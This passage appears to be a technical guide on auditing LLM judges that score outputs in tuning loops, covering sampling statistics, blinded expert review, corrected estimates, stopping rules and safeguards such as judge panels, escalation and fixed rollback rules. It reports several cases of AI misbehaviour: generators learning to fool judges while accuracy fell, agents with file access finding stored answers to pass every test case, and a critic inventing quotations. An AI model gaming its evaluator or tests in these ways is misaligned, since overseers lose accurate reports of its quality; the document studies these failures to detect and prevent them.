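When the objective changes, the expert only needs to judge the stored outputs whose verdicts differ between the old and new criteria. The expert should judge the randomly sampled outputs by professional standards rather than the loop's current rubric. Otherwise, the audit will miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

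A team whose generator covers several topics should also sample enough outputs from each topic for expert review. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that several judges looked reasonably well calibrated on data pooled across domains, even though their scores had drifted substantially within single domains. A judge that overrates advice on apples by 20 points and underrates advice on rice by 20 points would look accurate on an equal mix of the two.

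### What a clean sample can prove

An expert checks 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds nothing wrong. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If a share e of all accepted outputs is bad, the probability of drawing n good ones in a row is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

Setting the probability of finding no errors to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 50 outputs, the limit is about 6%. If 6% of the accepted outputs were bad, the expert would still find none in about one audit out of twenty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors.

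The rule limits the share of accepted outputs that are bad, which is not the same as the false acceptance rate. When the generator is usually right, even a useless judge can do well on this measure. If 3% of outputs are bad, a judge that accepts everything has about a one-in-five chance of making no errors in an audit of 50 acceptances.

### Hiding the agent's verdict

One way to audit the judge is to show an expert its verdict and ask for corrections. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. The main experiment used quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, each labelled by five people. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

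When people worked unaided, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When they could see its suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, and telling them the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The unaided group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while a group that saw the suggestions applied it to 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. People who saw the suggestions took longer per quote, perhaps partly because they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

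Experts should not see the judge's score or explanation, the round number, or whether an output came from the random or the targeted sample. This blinding takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave open. The labels in their study were also a matter of interpretation, which makes them easier to influence than judgments about a wrong dosage. If two experts have both seen the judge's verdict, their agreement is not independent evidence, because the verdict may have influenced both.

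### Correcting the acceptance rate with the judge's error rates

The audit covers 100 outputs, but the judge may have scored thousands. A team can use the expert's labels to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. Let θ be the share of outputs that are good, s the share of good outputs that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), and f the false acceptance rate, which is one minus its specificity. With a as the judge's acceptance rate, Zhou's formula for it becomes:

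a = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (a − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and worked out a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f.

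If a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones accepts 60% of a chatbot's answers, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), so 50% of the answers are good. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 expert labels. The raw acceptance rate was too high when fewer than 75% of outputs were good and too low when more were. The raw rate's 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

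After several rounds of training, the judge accepts 78% of the chatbot's answers. Using the error rates from the original audit, the team calculates (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.80 and concludes that 80% of the answers are now good.

### How the old error rates go stale

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of good outputs changes. In a simulation, they kept that share at 50% in the outputs under test and varied it from 25% to 75% in the expert-labelled set, and the estimate stayed unbiased. The correction can therefore work in a tuning loop, which is meant to change that share, but only if s and f stay the same. This requires the judge to catch new bad outputs as often as it caught the old ones.

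Training tends to break that assumption because the mistakes that the judge misses remain, like the missing safety warnings that it always accepted in the earlier example. If the judge now accepts 66% of bad answers, the acceptance rate for a chatbot with 50% good answers is also 78% (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.66 × 0.50). This could happen without any change in the judge if missing warnings had grown from 30% to 66% of the bad answers.

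The same 78% therefore fits a chatbot that has improved by 30 points and one that hasn't improved. Scoring more answers with the same judge can't show which is true. A fresh audit of 100 random answers can, and in the case without improvement it would look roughly like this:

| Expert's verdict | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Bad | 33 | 17 | 50 |

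Based on the expert's labels alone, the share of good answers is 50%, plus or minus 10 points, which rules out 80%. The new false acceptance rate is 33 out of 50, or 66%, plus or minus about 13 points, so the old rate of 30% is no longer plausible.

A related mistake is to use one set of judge error rates to compare two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge, its raw score was 13 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

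The correction failed because the judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's: s − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this difference, so when the judge can barely tell good answers from bad, a small error in f becomes a large error in the result. The judge's error rates may well also differ between two checkpoints of one generator if one has trained against the judge for longer, even though checkpoints usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or differs between models. In the chatbot example, s − f fell from 0.60 to 0.24.

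### Prediction-powered inference

A second correction doesn't need the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all outputs and subtracts the judge's average error in the audit:

θ = (judge's acceptance rate on all outputs) − (judge's acceptance rate − expert's acceptance rate, both in the audit)

In the fresh audit, the judge accepted 78 answers and the expert accepted 50, so the judge's acceptance rate was 28 points too high. Subtracting 28 points from the overall 78% gives 50%. This correction also becomes outdated. In the original audit, the judge accepted 60% and the expert 50%, so a team that kept using that 10-point gap would report 68%.

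With a fresh random audit, the estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but its margin of error depends on the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the simple version:

variance = a(1 − a) / n + [f(1 − θ) + (1 − s)θ − (a − θ)²] / m

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge scored, and m is the number in the audit. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 audited ones, the margin is about ±11 points, compared with ±10 from the expert's 100 labels alone. Including the judge widens the margin because the judge now disagrees with the expert on 38% of answers, and those disagreements vary more from answer to answer than the expert's verdicts do.

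A tuned version avoids most of this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

θ = (expert's acceptance rate in the audit) + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the audit)

If the judge accepts a larger share of the audited answers than of the others, the audit probably contains slightly too many good answers, so the formula lowers the expert's figure. Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge tracks the expert. In the example, it falls from about 0.57 with the original error rates to 0.32 with the new ones. The table shows the 95% margins for both cases when half of the answers are good, calculated with the formulas in Chen and colleagues.

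| Method | Judge accepts 30% of bad answers | Judge accepts 66% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's 100 labels alone | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |
| Correction by error rates, from a fresh audit | ±13.6 | ±34.1 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±9.1 | ±11.1 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±8.0 | ±9.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the simple prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the correction by error rates if the audited outputs are drawn at random from the same batch as the rest. Without a fresh audit, the correction by error rates has the advantage of tolerating a change in overall quality. But in a tuning loop the judge's error rates are likely to change too, so a fresh audit with the tuned estimate is safer.

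Correcting for a judge's error rates can also use expert time poorly. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of expert labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

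### How few expert labels are enough?

A good judge reduces the number of expert labels needed, but only to a limited extent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number falls by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. In the example, the original error rates give a correlation of 0.61, which would save about 37% of the labels. The new error rates give a correlation of 0.29, which would save about 8%.

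In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations and concluded that a judge's squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The original judge falls just short of 0.4, and the later judge is at about 0.08. Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 expert labels, and the accompanying software does not calculate any statistics with fewer.

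The simulations also show that high agreement doesn't make a judge's raw scores safe for statistical tests. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant.

Tuning the weight has a cost of its own, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Earlier work had suggested that the tuned estimate could never do worse than expert labels alone, but that holds only in large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated exactly when it does worse. For normally distributed scores, and with as many judged outputs as the team wants, the correlation has to exceed:

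1 / √(m − 2)

With 20 expert labels, the required correlation is 0.24, which the later judge in the example barely exceeds. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other solves this, but raises the required correlation to 0.35. Accept-or-reject verdicts have separate thresholds, which also depend on how common good outputs are.

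*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a different method for small audits. It estimates quality and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the expert labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs as one group. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. The method makes estimates from a small audit more accurate, but it still needs labels for the current generator's outputs, so it can't make an old audit valid again.

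### Why a fixed reference set is not enough

Labelling one set of outputs and keeping it for the whole project would be much cheaper than repeated audits, but such a set is useful only for detecting changes in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. The items and their labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

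The monitor has to check the gap repeatedly without raising frequent false alarms. Li tested the common practice of re-running a standard significance test on recent scores whenever a new one arrives, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the cases where nothing had changed. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and these chances add up over hundreds of tests.

Li's alternative is a monitor that starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check the stake after every score, and that limit still holds. In the main experiment, the monitor detected in all 60 runs that a provider had replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it never attributed the change to the system under evaluation.

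Anchors would be a sensible precaution in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, where the judge changes during training, but they can't detect judge hacking. In the chatbot example, the judge would score the anchors, which are old answers, the same as before, even as its false acceptance rate on new answers rose from 30% to 66%. Li's monitor would also miss the hacking, because it checks for falling scores and a hacked judge's scores rise.

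In the 2026 position paper *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Laura Dietz of the University of New Hampshire, who also led the study of the Umbrela judge, gives a more general argument against fixed references. Researchers validate judges for search systems by showing that a judge agrees with human assessors on an existing set of systems, and they assume that it will also agree on future ones. Encouraged by this result, developers build similar judges into their systems to rank documents or select training data. These systems often improve by human standards too, but their outputs also become more like what the judge rates highly. The original agreement is therefore less and less reliable as evidence that the judge would agree with human assessors on the systems now in use.

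Dietz adds that a judge can only distinguish systems on the points it checks. Once all the good systems satisfy those points, they get similar scores even if people would see differences. Common safeguards, such as using several judges or varying the prompts, offer limited protection because developers can build those into their systems as well. Dietz concludes that each development cycle needs fresh human judgements of the current systems.

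The paper is about search and reports no new experiment. Its argument applies even more directly to a tuning loop, where training rewards the generator for satisfying the judge from the first step, so the generator doesn't need several years to adopt it. The argument is weaker where Dietz says that developers can't embed human judgement in a system as they can an LLM judge, because a reward model does something similar with people's past choices. An audit therefore stays independent only if the team keeps the audit's labels out of training. If the team uses the expert's verdicts to rewrite the rubric, it needs new outputs to test the rewrite.

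### Eleven rounds of advice for rice farmers

In one study of farming advice, crop scientists saw quality rise and then fall as an agent kept revising its work. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used data covering soil, weather, farming methods and yields over three years for 28 rice fields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan. They trained a statistical model to predict yield and charted which factors mattered most to its predictions.

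In round 0, Claude Sonnet 4 turned the chart into advice for farmers. In each of the next ten rounds, it reviewed its previous advice, wrote code for further analyses, received the results and rewrote the advice. The model's weights never changed, and no outside judge told it what to improve.

Twelve crop scientists with PhDs and 14 LLMs from five companies then scored the advice from all 11 rounds. They rated it from 1 to 7 on specificity, clarity, conciseness, practicality, relevance to the farm, attention to costs and scientific credibility. Each evaluator saw the rounds in random order, without round numbers.

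| Average score | Round 0 | Highest | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| LLM judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The agent's text improved in the early rounds. In round 0, the agent recommended "shallow flooding during hot periods" without giving a depth or temperature. In round 3, it specified a water depth of 3 to 5 centimetres in cool periods and told farmers to protect the crop if maximum temperatures stayed below 22°C for more than five days. In later rounds it added financial simulations and risk measures, and by round 10 it had produced 93 charts. The scientists' average score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.83 to 2.33.

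The LLM judges scored every criterion too high, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. A team using only their scores from the first and last rounds would have concluded that the advice had improved by 0.4 points, but the scientists thought it had become one point worse.

The judges were much better at ranking the rounds. The rank correlation between their average scores and the scientists' was 0.58 for clarity, 0.90 for scientific credibility and 0.76 overall. These figures are uncertain because there were only 11 rounds, and the interval for the overall correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.94. The judges' highest-scoring round was always within one round of the scientists', both overall and on each criterion.

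Individual judges varied far more than the panel average suggests. Gemini 3.0 Pro came within one round of the scientists' peak on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one, the worst result of the 14 judges. A judge picking rounds at random would succeed about 27% of the time, or on roughly two of the eight measures. One model's result can't establish that self-preference was the cause, but it is a good reason not to let a model decide when its own work is finished.

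Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a stopping procedure based on these results. Experts score every round of one pilot run, and the team keeps only judges whose scores peak within one round of the experts' scores, excluding any from the generator's model family. In later runs, refinement stops when the remaining judges' best score no longer improves, and an expert checks only the selected output. They present this as guidance from a single case, not a validated method. A pilot is also weak evidence for choosing judges, because it supplies only one curve, the eight measures overlap, and with 14 candidates a judge could do well partly by luck.

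### When should the loop stop?

The procedure depends on the judges' scores falling when quality falls. They did in the rice study, where the agent never received those scores. In a tuning loop, the generator trains to raise them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a rule that waited for the reward to peak would not have stopped the training. Judges that play no part in training may give an earlier warning, but the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 show that they can also miss the problem. A stopping rule for training should therefore use the expert's verdicts:

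1. Save a copy of the generator at each audit, and estimate its quality from a fresh random sample that the expert judges blind.
2. Keep the copy with the highest audited quality as the current best.
3. Pause training if the judge's acceptance rate rises clearly while audited quality doesn't, or if its false acceptance rate has clearly risen.
4. Stop when two audits in a row fail to beat the current best.
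5. Audit the chosen copy again on new outputs before using it.

In the chatbot example, the third step would pause the loop when acceptance reached 78% and audited quality was still 50%. In the rice study, if we treat the scientists' average for each round as an audit, the fourth step would have ended refinement by round 5 at the latest. If every copy is saved, stopping late wastes training time but doesn't lose the best version.

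The final audit is necessary because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. If six copies each produce good outputs 50% of the time, and the expert judges 100 outputs from each, the highest score will average about 56%.

The rule can respond only to changes that the audits detect. When about half of the outputs are good, two audits of 100 outputs each can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so a slow decline could continue for several rounds. Noise can also cause the rule to stop a loop that is still improving. If quality rises by five points between audits, the second audit has about a one in four chance of giving the lower result.

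Giving both copies of the generator the same new questions reduces the margin of error on the difference between them. If the expert's verdict differs between the two on only 20 of 100 questions, the margin falls from about 14 points to about 9. Larger audits also reduce it, but halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

A single average can also hide a trade-off that matters to the expert. In the rice study, conciseness was already falling while other qualities improved, so no round was best on everything. A team could set a minimum score for each essential criterion, such as safety, and reject any copy that scores below it, even if its average is high.

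Expert scores can also reward the wrong thing. The crop scientists' scores for attention to costs rose until rounds 7 and 8, although the data contained no prices or costs and the agent had no basis for its financial advice. The advice met the criterion simply by addressing costs. A stopping rule based on this criterion alone would have kept the agent running for four or five rounds after the overall advice began to get worse.

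## Which designs limit the damage when the agent is wrong?

An audit can reveal that a judge has gone wrong, but by then the generator has usually trained on some of the judge's bad verdicts. Other designs try to prevent or contain the damage while the loop runs. Each works well against only some failures.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of judges | One judge's peculiar errors | More judge calls | Errors that the judges share |
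| Escalation to an expert | Verdicts the judge is unsure of | Expert time | Confident mistakes |
| Debate training | Flaws the judge overlooks by itself | Slower, more complex training | Flaws the critic can't see or explain |
| Limits on movement | Large, sudden changes | Slower improvement | Small changes that do harm |
| External measurement | Errors that no reader could see in the output | Time and money | Whatever the measurement misses |
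| Fixed acceptance rules | Broken or harmful edits, leaked answers | Repeated test runs | Errors in the tests themselves |

### Several judges instead of one

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and its answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

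Kohli expresses the loss as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise the figure above 2.6. Choosing the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges on the same kind of data. In that study, replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker ones that made different errors raised the accuracy of small panels by at most 1.1 points.

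A panel still helps a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat the average member by 4.5 points. The benefit probably depends on how good the members are. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tested LLMs as judges of debate speeches, found that combining three weak judges gained five points but combining strong ones gained nothing.

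A stricter panel accepts an output only if every judge approves. In the medical study of missing information, this rule roughly halved wrongful approvals. But Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. A loop that required unanimity would have discarded the other 681 items and still trained on the 29 wrong verdicts.

Asking one judge several times helps even less, because it reduces only random error. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from the same judge for each solution in their mathematics experiment, and the generator still learned to fool it.

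### Sending uncertain cases to an expert

Cases that an LLM judge is likely to get wrong could go to another evaluator. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this that guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with human evaluators. The team tuning the model chooses the rate, such as 90%, and the method calculates how confident the judge must be for its verdict to count.

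Suppose an expert has labelled 500 outputs. The team sorts the judge's verdicts on them by confidence and starts with the most confident. It then lowers the threshold in steps, and at each step it calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with the expert. It stops before that limit passes 10%. If 200 verdicts lie above the threshold, no more than 14 of them may disagree with the expert. That is a disagreement rate of 7%, and the remaining three points allow for a lucky sample. In symbols, the method promises that

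P(judge agrees with the human, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In this example, α and δ are both 0.1.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' method decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. The method escalates cases to a stronger LLM, and the other 37% received no verdict. Having an expert decide those would take about 4,700 reviews in a training run with 12,800 outputs, so a tuning loop would have to leave most of the undecided outputs out of training.

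The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It still held under a mild change, when the calibration and test conversations came from different chatbots. But the proof doesn't cover such changes, and a tuning loop changes the cases every round, so the threshold needs to be recalibrated with fresh labels as training proceeds.

The guarantee also applies only on average. If 5% of the outputs that a judge is confident about share the same dangerous flaw, the judge can accept every flawed one and still agree with the expert 95% of the time. Training on its verdicts can then make the flaw more common.

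*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) aims to reduce the number of undecided cases by letting an unsure judge search the web and try again. With a permitted error rate of 20%, this let a small Qwen judge decide 82% of one set of factual questions, up from 7%. Average error stayed within the target for all 32 combinations of judge, generator and dataset. With a permitted error rate of 5%, however, the judges could decide almost none of the harder questions. The remaining cases would go to a person, but Badshah and colleagues did not carry out that step.

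When expert time is short, a team also has to choose which undecided cases to send to experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates uncertainty caused by the judge's missing information from uncertainty caused by real disagreement among experts. Another expert label reduces only the first kind, and the judge's stated confidence did not help identify it. In a test with loaded dice, the judge reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die, and 15 when it had enough to predict the rolls almost perfectly.

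On sentence pairs like Kohli's, ranking cases by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error per label than ranking them by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest labels so far worked about as well. New outputs in a tuning loop have no labels, so a team could count labels by topic instead. If most of the existing labels concern apples, for example, the team would send the expert more answers about rice.

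### Training a critic against the generator

Kenton and colleagues tried to protect their weak judge by also showing it a critic's argument against each solution. The same model wrote the solution as generator and then argued as critic that it was wrong. The judge read both texts and cast eight votes. If six favoured the solution, the generator scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell without a critic, but reached 74.7% and stayed near that level with one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. For a team without an answer key, the stability matters more than the extra two points.

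The method slowed training, partly because half of each batch went to the critic and partly because two competing roles needed a learning rate four times lower. It also needed a word limit, because in early runs without one the critic swayed the judge by writing at length and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

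Several alternatives did not help. A judge that compared two solutions was hacked faster than one that read a single solution. Making the generator number its steps lowered its peak accuracy, and a critic that did not train alongside the generator was no better than having no critic.

These results all come from mathematics, where a critic can often point to a faulty line. Crop advice would be a harder test. If the generator recommends a pesticide that is no longer legal, a critic built from the same model may lack the same information and fail to flag the error.

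### Limits on how far the loop can move

A penalty on KL divergence limits how far the generator moves in any direction from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping early.

A small change in the model can do a lot of harm. Suppose 15% of a chatbot's answers leave out a safety warning before training. Raising that share to 50% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.34 from the original model. Always choosing the best of three answers produces a divergence of 0.43, so a divergence penalty strict enough to prevent the increase in omissions could also block much useful learning.

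Loops that edit prompts can limit the size of each edit. Wahi's limits allow two changed instructions and one new example per round, or more for an approved restructuring. Limiting edits makes a bad change easier to trace, but one edit within the limits still cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### Measurements that don't depend on an LLM

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. When GPT-4 also judged the plans, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A program that checks each move against the rules can't make that mistake. When GPT-4 revised its plans using the errors the program found, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

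Few expert fields have such a program. Samani and Atkeson point out that a physical measurement can be noisy, late, incomplete or only a proxy for what people want. A docking score arrives in minutes but doesn't show that a molecule enters cells. A laboratory assay is better evidence but costs more. In farming, the measurement may have to wait months for a harvest.

A team can still use slow measurements to decide which version to keep. It could run a quick check on every round's outputs and send a small random sample of molecules to the laboratory every third round. If the assay results have worsened, the team restores an earlier saved copy. As in an expert audit, the sample should include some molecules that the judge rejected.

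Training directly on a measurement brings back the original problem, because the measurement can reward something people don't want, like the unverified sign-ups in Park and Choi's experiment.

### Rules that no judge can override

After the failures in the document and code loops, Wahi rebuilt the system so that no LLM could approve its own change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes the result. One LLM diagnoses the failed cases, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can apply it. A coordinating agent does that, in three steps:

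1. It runs mechanical checks, which reject edits that are too large, that tell the working agent to read files or run commands, or that break the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection.
2. It asks the Teacher whether the edit states a general rule or merely memorises a test case.
3. It applies the edit and runs the tests again. If the pass rate falls and revisions don't repair it, the coordinating agent restores the old prompt.

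Part of the test set is held out from the LLMs that write and review edits. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi treats this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain is only two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

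Wahi discovered another safeguard by accident. One contract case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reader would do. Agents with file access found stored answers from earlier runs and passed all 47 cases in the suite, including that one. Without file access, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now includes an impossible case on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agronomist could similarly add a question about a crop disease that doesn't exist. If the judge starts accepting confident treatment plans for it, the team knows there is a problem without reviewing anything new.

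The rules logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of editing.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, so testing the result was more useful than having an LLM read the text. The total of 13 probably overstates what the rules prevented. The two edits with too many examples occurred because the LLM's instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed one. Wahi also writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder.

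The mechanical checks take almost no compute. In one recorded run, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

Wahi lists several failures that the rules don't prevent. A judge may still treat a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term, or reject a correct explanation because it lacks an expected phrase. The Teacher is an LLM with the same weaknesses as other judges, and an optimiser that gets three attempts may learn what it tends to accept. The mechanical checks stop only the problems that someone anticipated.

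Rollback can also miss harmful edits, because the tests rely on stored labels and, in some suites, on an LLM's verdicts, which can be wrong. The edit that stuffed explanations with keywords raised the pass rate, and deleting the tax rules made the agent's answer match a wrong label. A rule that reverses edits only when the pass rate falls would have kept both. Held-out cases with the same judge and labelling error would not have exposed them either.

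### Keeping the expert and automating the code

A team can avoid many of these problems by replacing only the engineer with an agent. The expert still reviews outputs, and the agent turns the expert's comments into code. FRAGMENTA's Human-Agent mode works this way, and it found the most docking hits in the laboratory deployment. Because the agent doesn't judge the outputs, its chemical preferences have less influence on the objective.

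The agent can still misunderstand a comment or write the wrong rule, like FRAGMENTA's faulty bonus for spiro centres. A quick check is to run the new code on stored outputs before training and show the expert the few outputs whose scores changed most. A chemist would notice the mistake on seeing a spiro bonus for naphthalene, which has no spiro centre.

This arrangement doesn't save the expert's time, so it is a poor fit for loops that need thousands of verdicts. It suits loops where one comment can become a rule for every output. Because the expert's comments shape the objective, the team needs separate reviews to test whether the objective works.

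### How to spend 100 expert reviews

Suppose an agronomist can review 100 answers from a crop-advice chatbot over ten rounds of training. An agent scores the rest and rewrites the objective before rounds 4 and 8. The margins of error below apply to the estimated share of good answers when about half are good.

| Plan | Margin of each estimate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 before training | ±10 points | Everything that training or a new objective changes |
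| 10 in every round | ±31 points | Rare flaws and gradual decline |
| About 33 at the start and at each change of objective | ±17 points | Judge hacking between changes, and after the last one |

Using all the expert reviews at the start gives the best estimate of the judge's initial error rates, but has no other advantage. Those rates can change as the generator changes, and Fiedler showed how misleading old rates can be when a team applies them to a different model.

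Suppose a new flaw appears in round 5 and affects 20% of answers. Under the first plan, the agronomist never finds it. With ten reviews in every round, the agronomist has an 89% chance of seeing at least one example in round 5. Under the third plan, the agronomist would almost certainly find the flaw, but not until the review before round 8, after three rounds of training on it.

The third plan does better if, before round 4, the agent adds a bad rule that reverses the verdict on 10% of answers. The agronomist can then spend all 33 reviews on answers whose verdicts changed. Ten random answers would include only one whose verdict changed, on average, which isn't enough to tell a bad rule from an isolated mistake.

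A mixed plan covers more of these failures:

- 20 reviews before training;
- 5 random answers in each of rounds 2 to 9, or 40 in total;
- 10 answers with changed verdicts at each of the two changes of objective;
- 20 answers from the version that the team intends to use.

With five random answers per round, the chance of seeing the new flaw in round 5 falls to 67%, but the chance of seeing it by the end of round 6 is 89%. An agent that rewrites the objective every round would use up the reviews for changes almost immediately, so the team should collect its edits and introduce them together.

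Replacing the judge with a newer model also changes the objective, even if the rubric stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of cases before it scores anything important. If it can no longer distinguish good cases from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks them differently, the team should rescore its old outputs. A simple correction is enough only if all the scores have moved by a similar amount. The 20 answers from before training can be part of this fixed set without taking more of the experts' time.

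Even the mixed plan can't confirm small improvements, because its final 20 reviews have a margin of error of about ±22 points. They could reveal a large drop in quality but not a five-point gain. To measure that, the team would need many more reviews or an external measurement.
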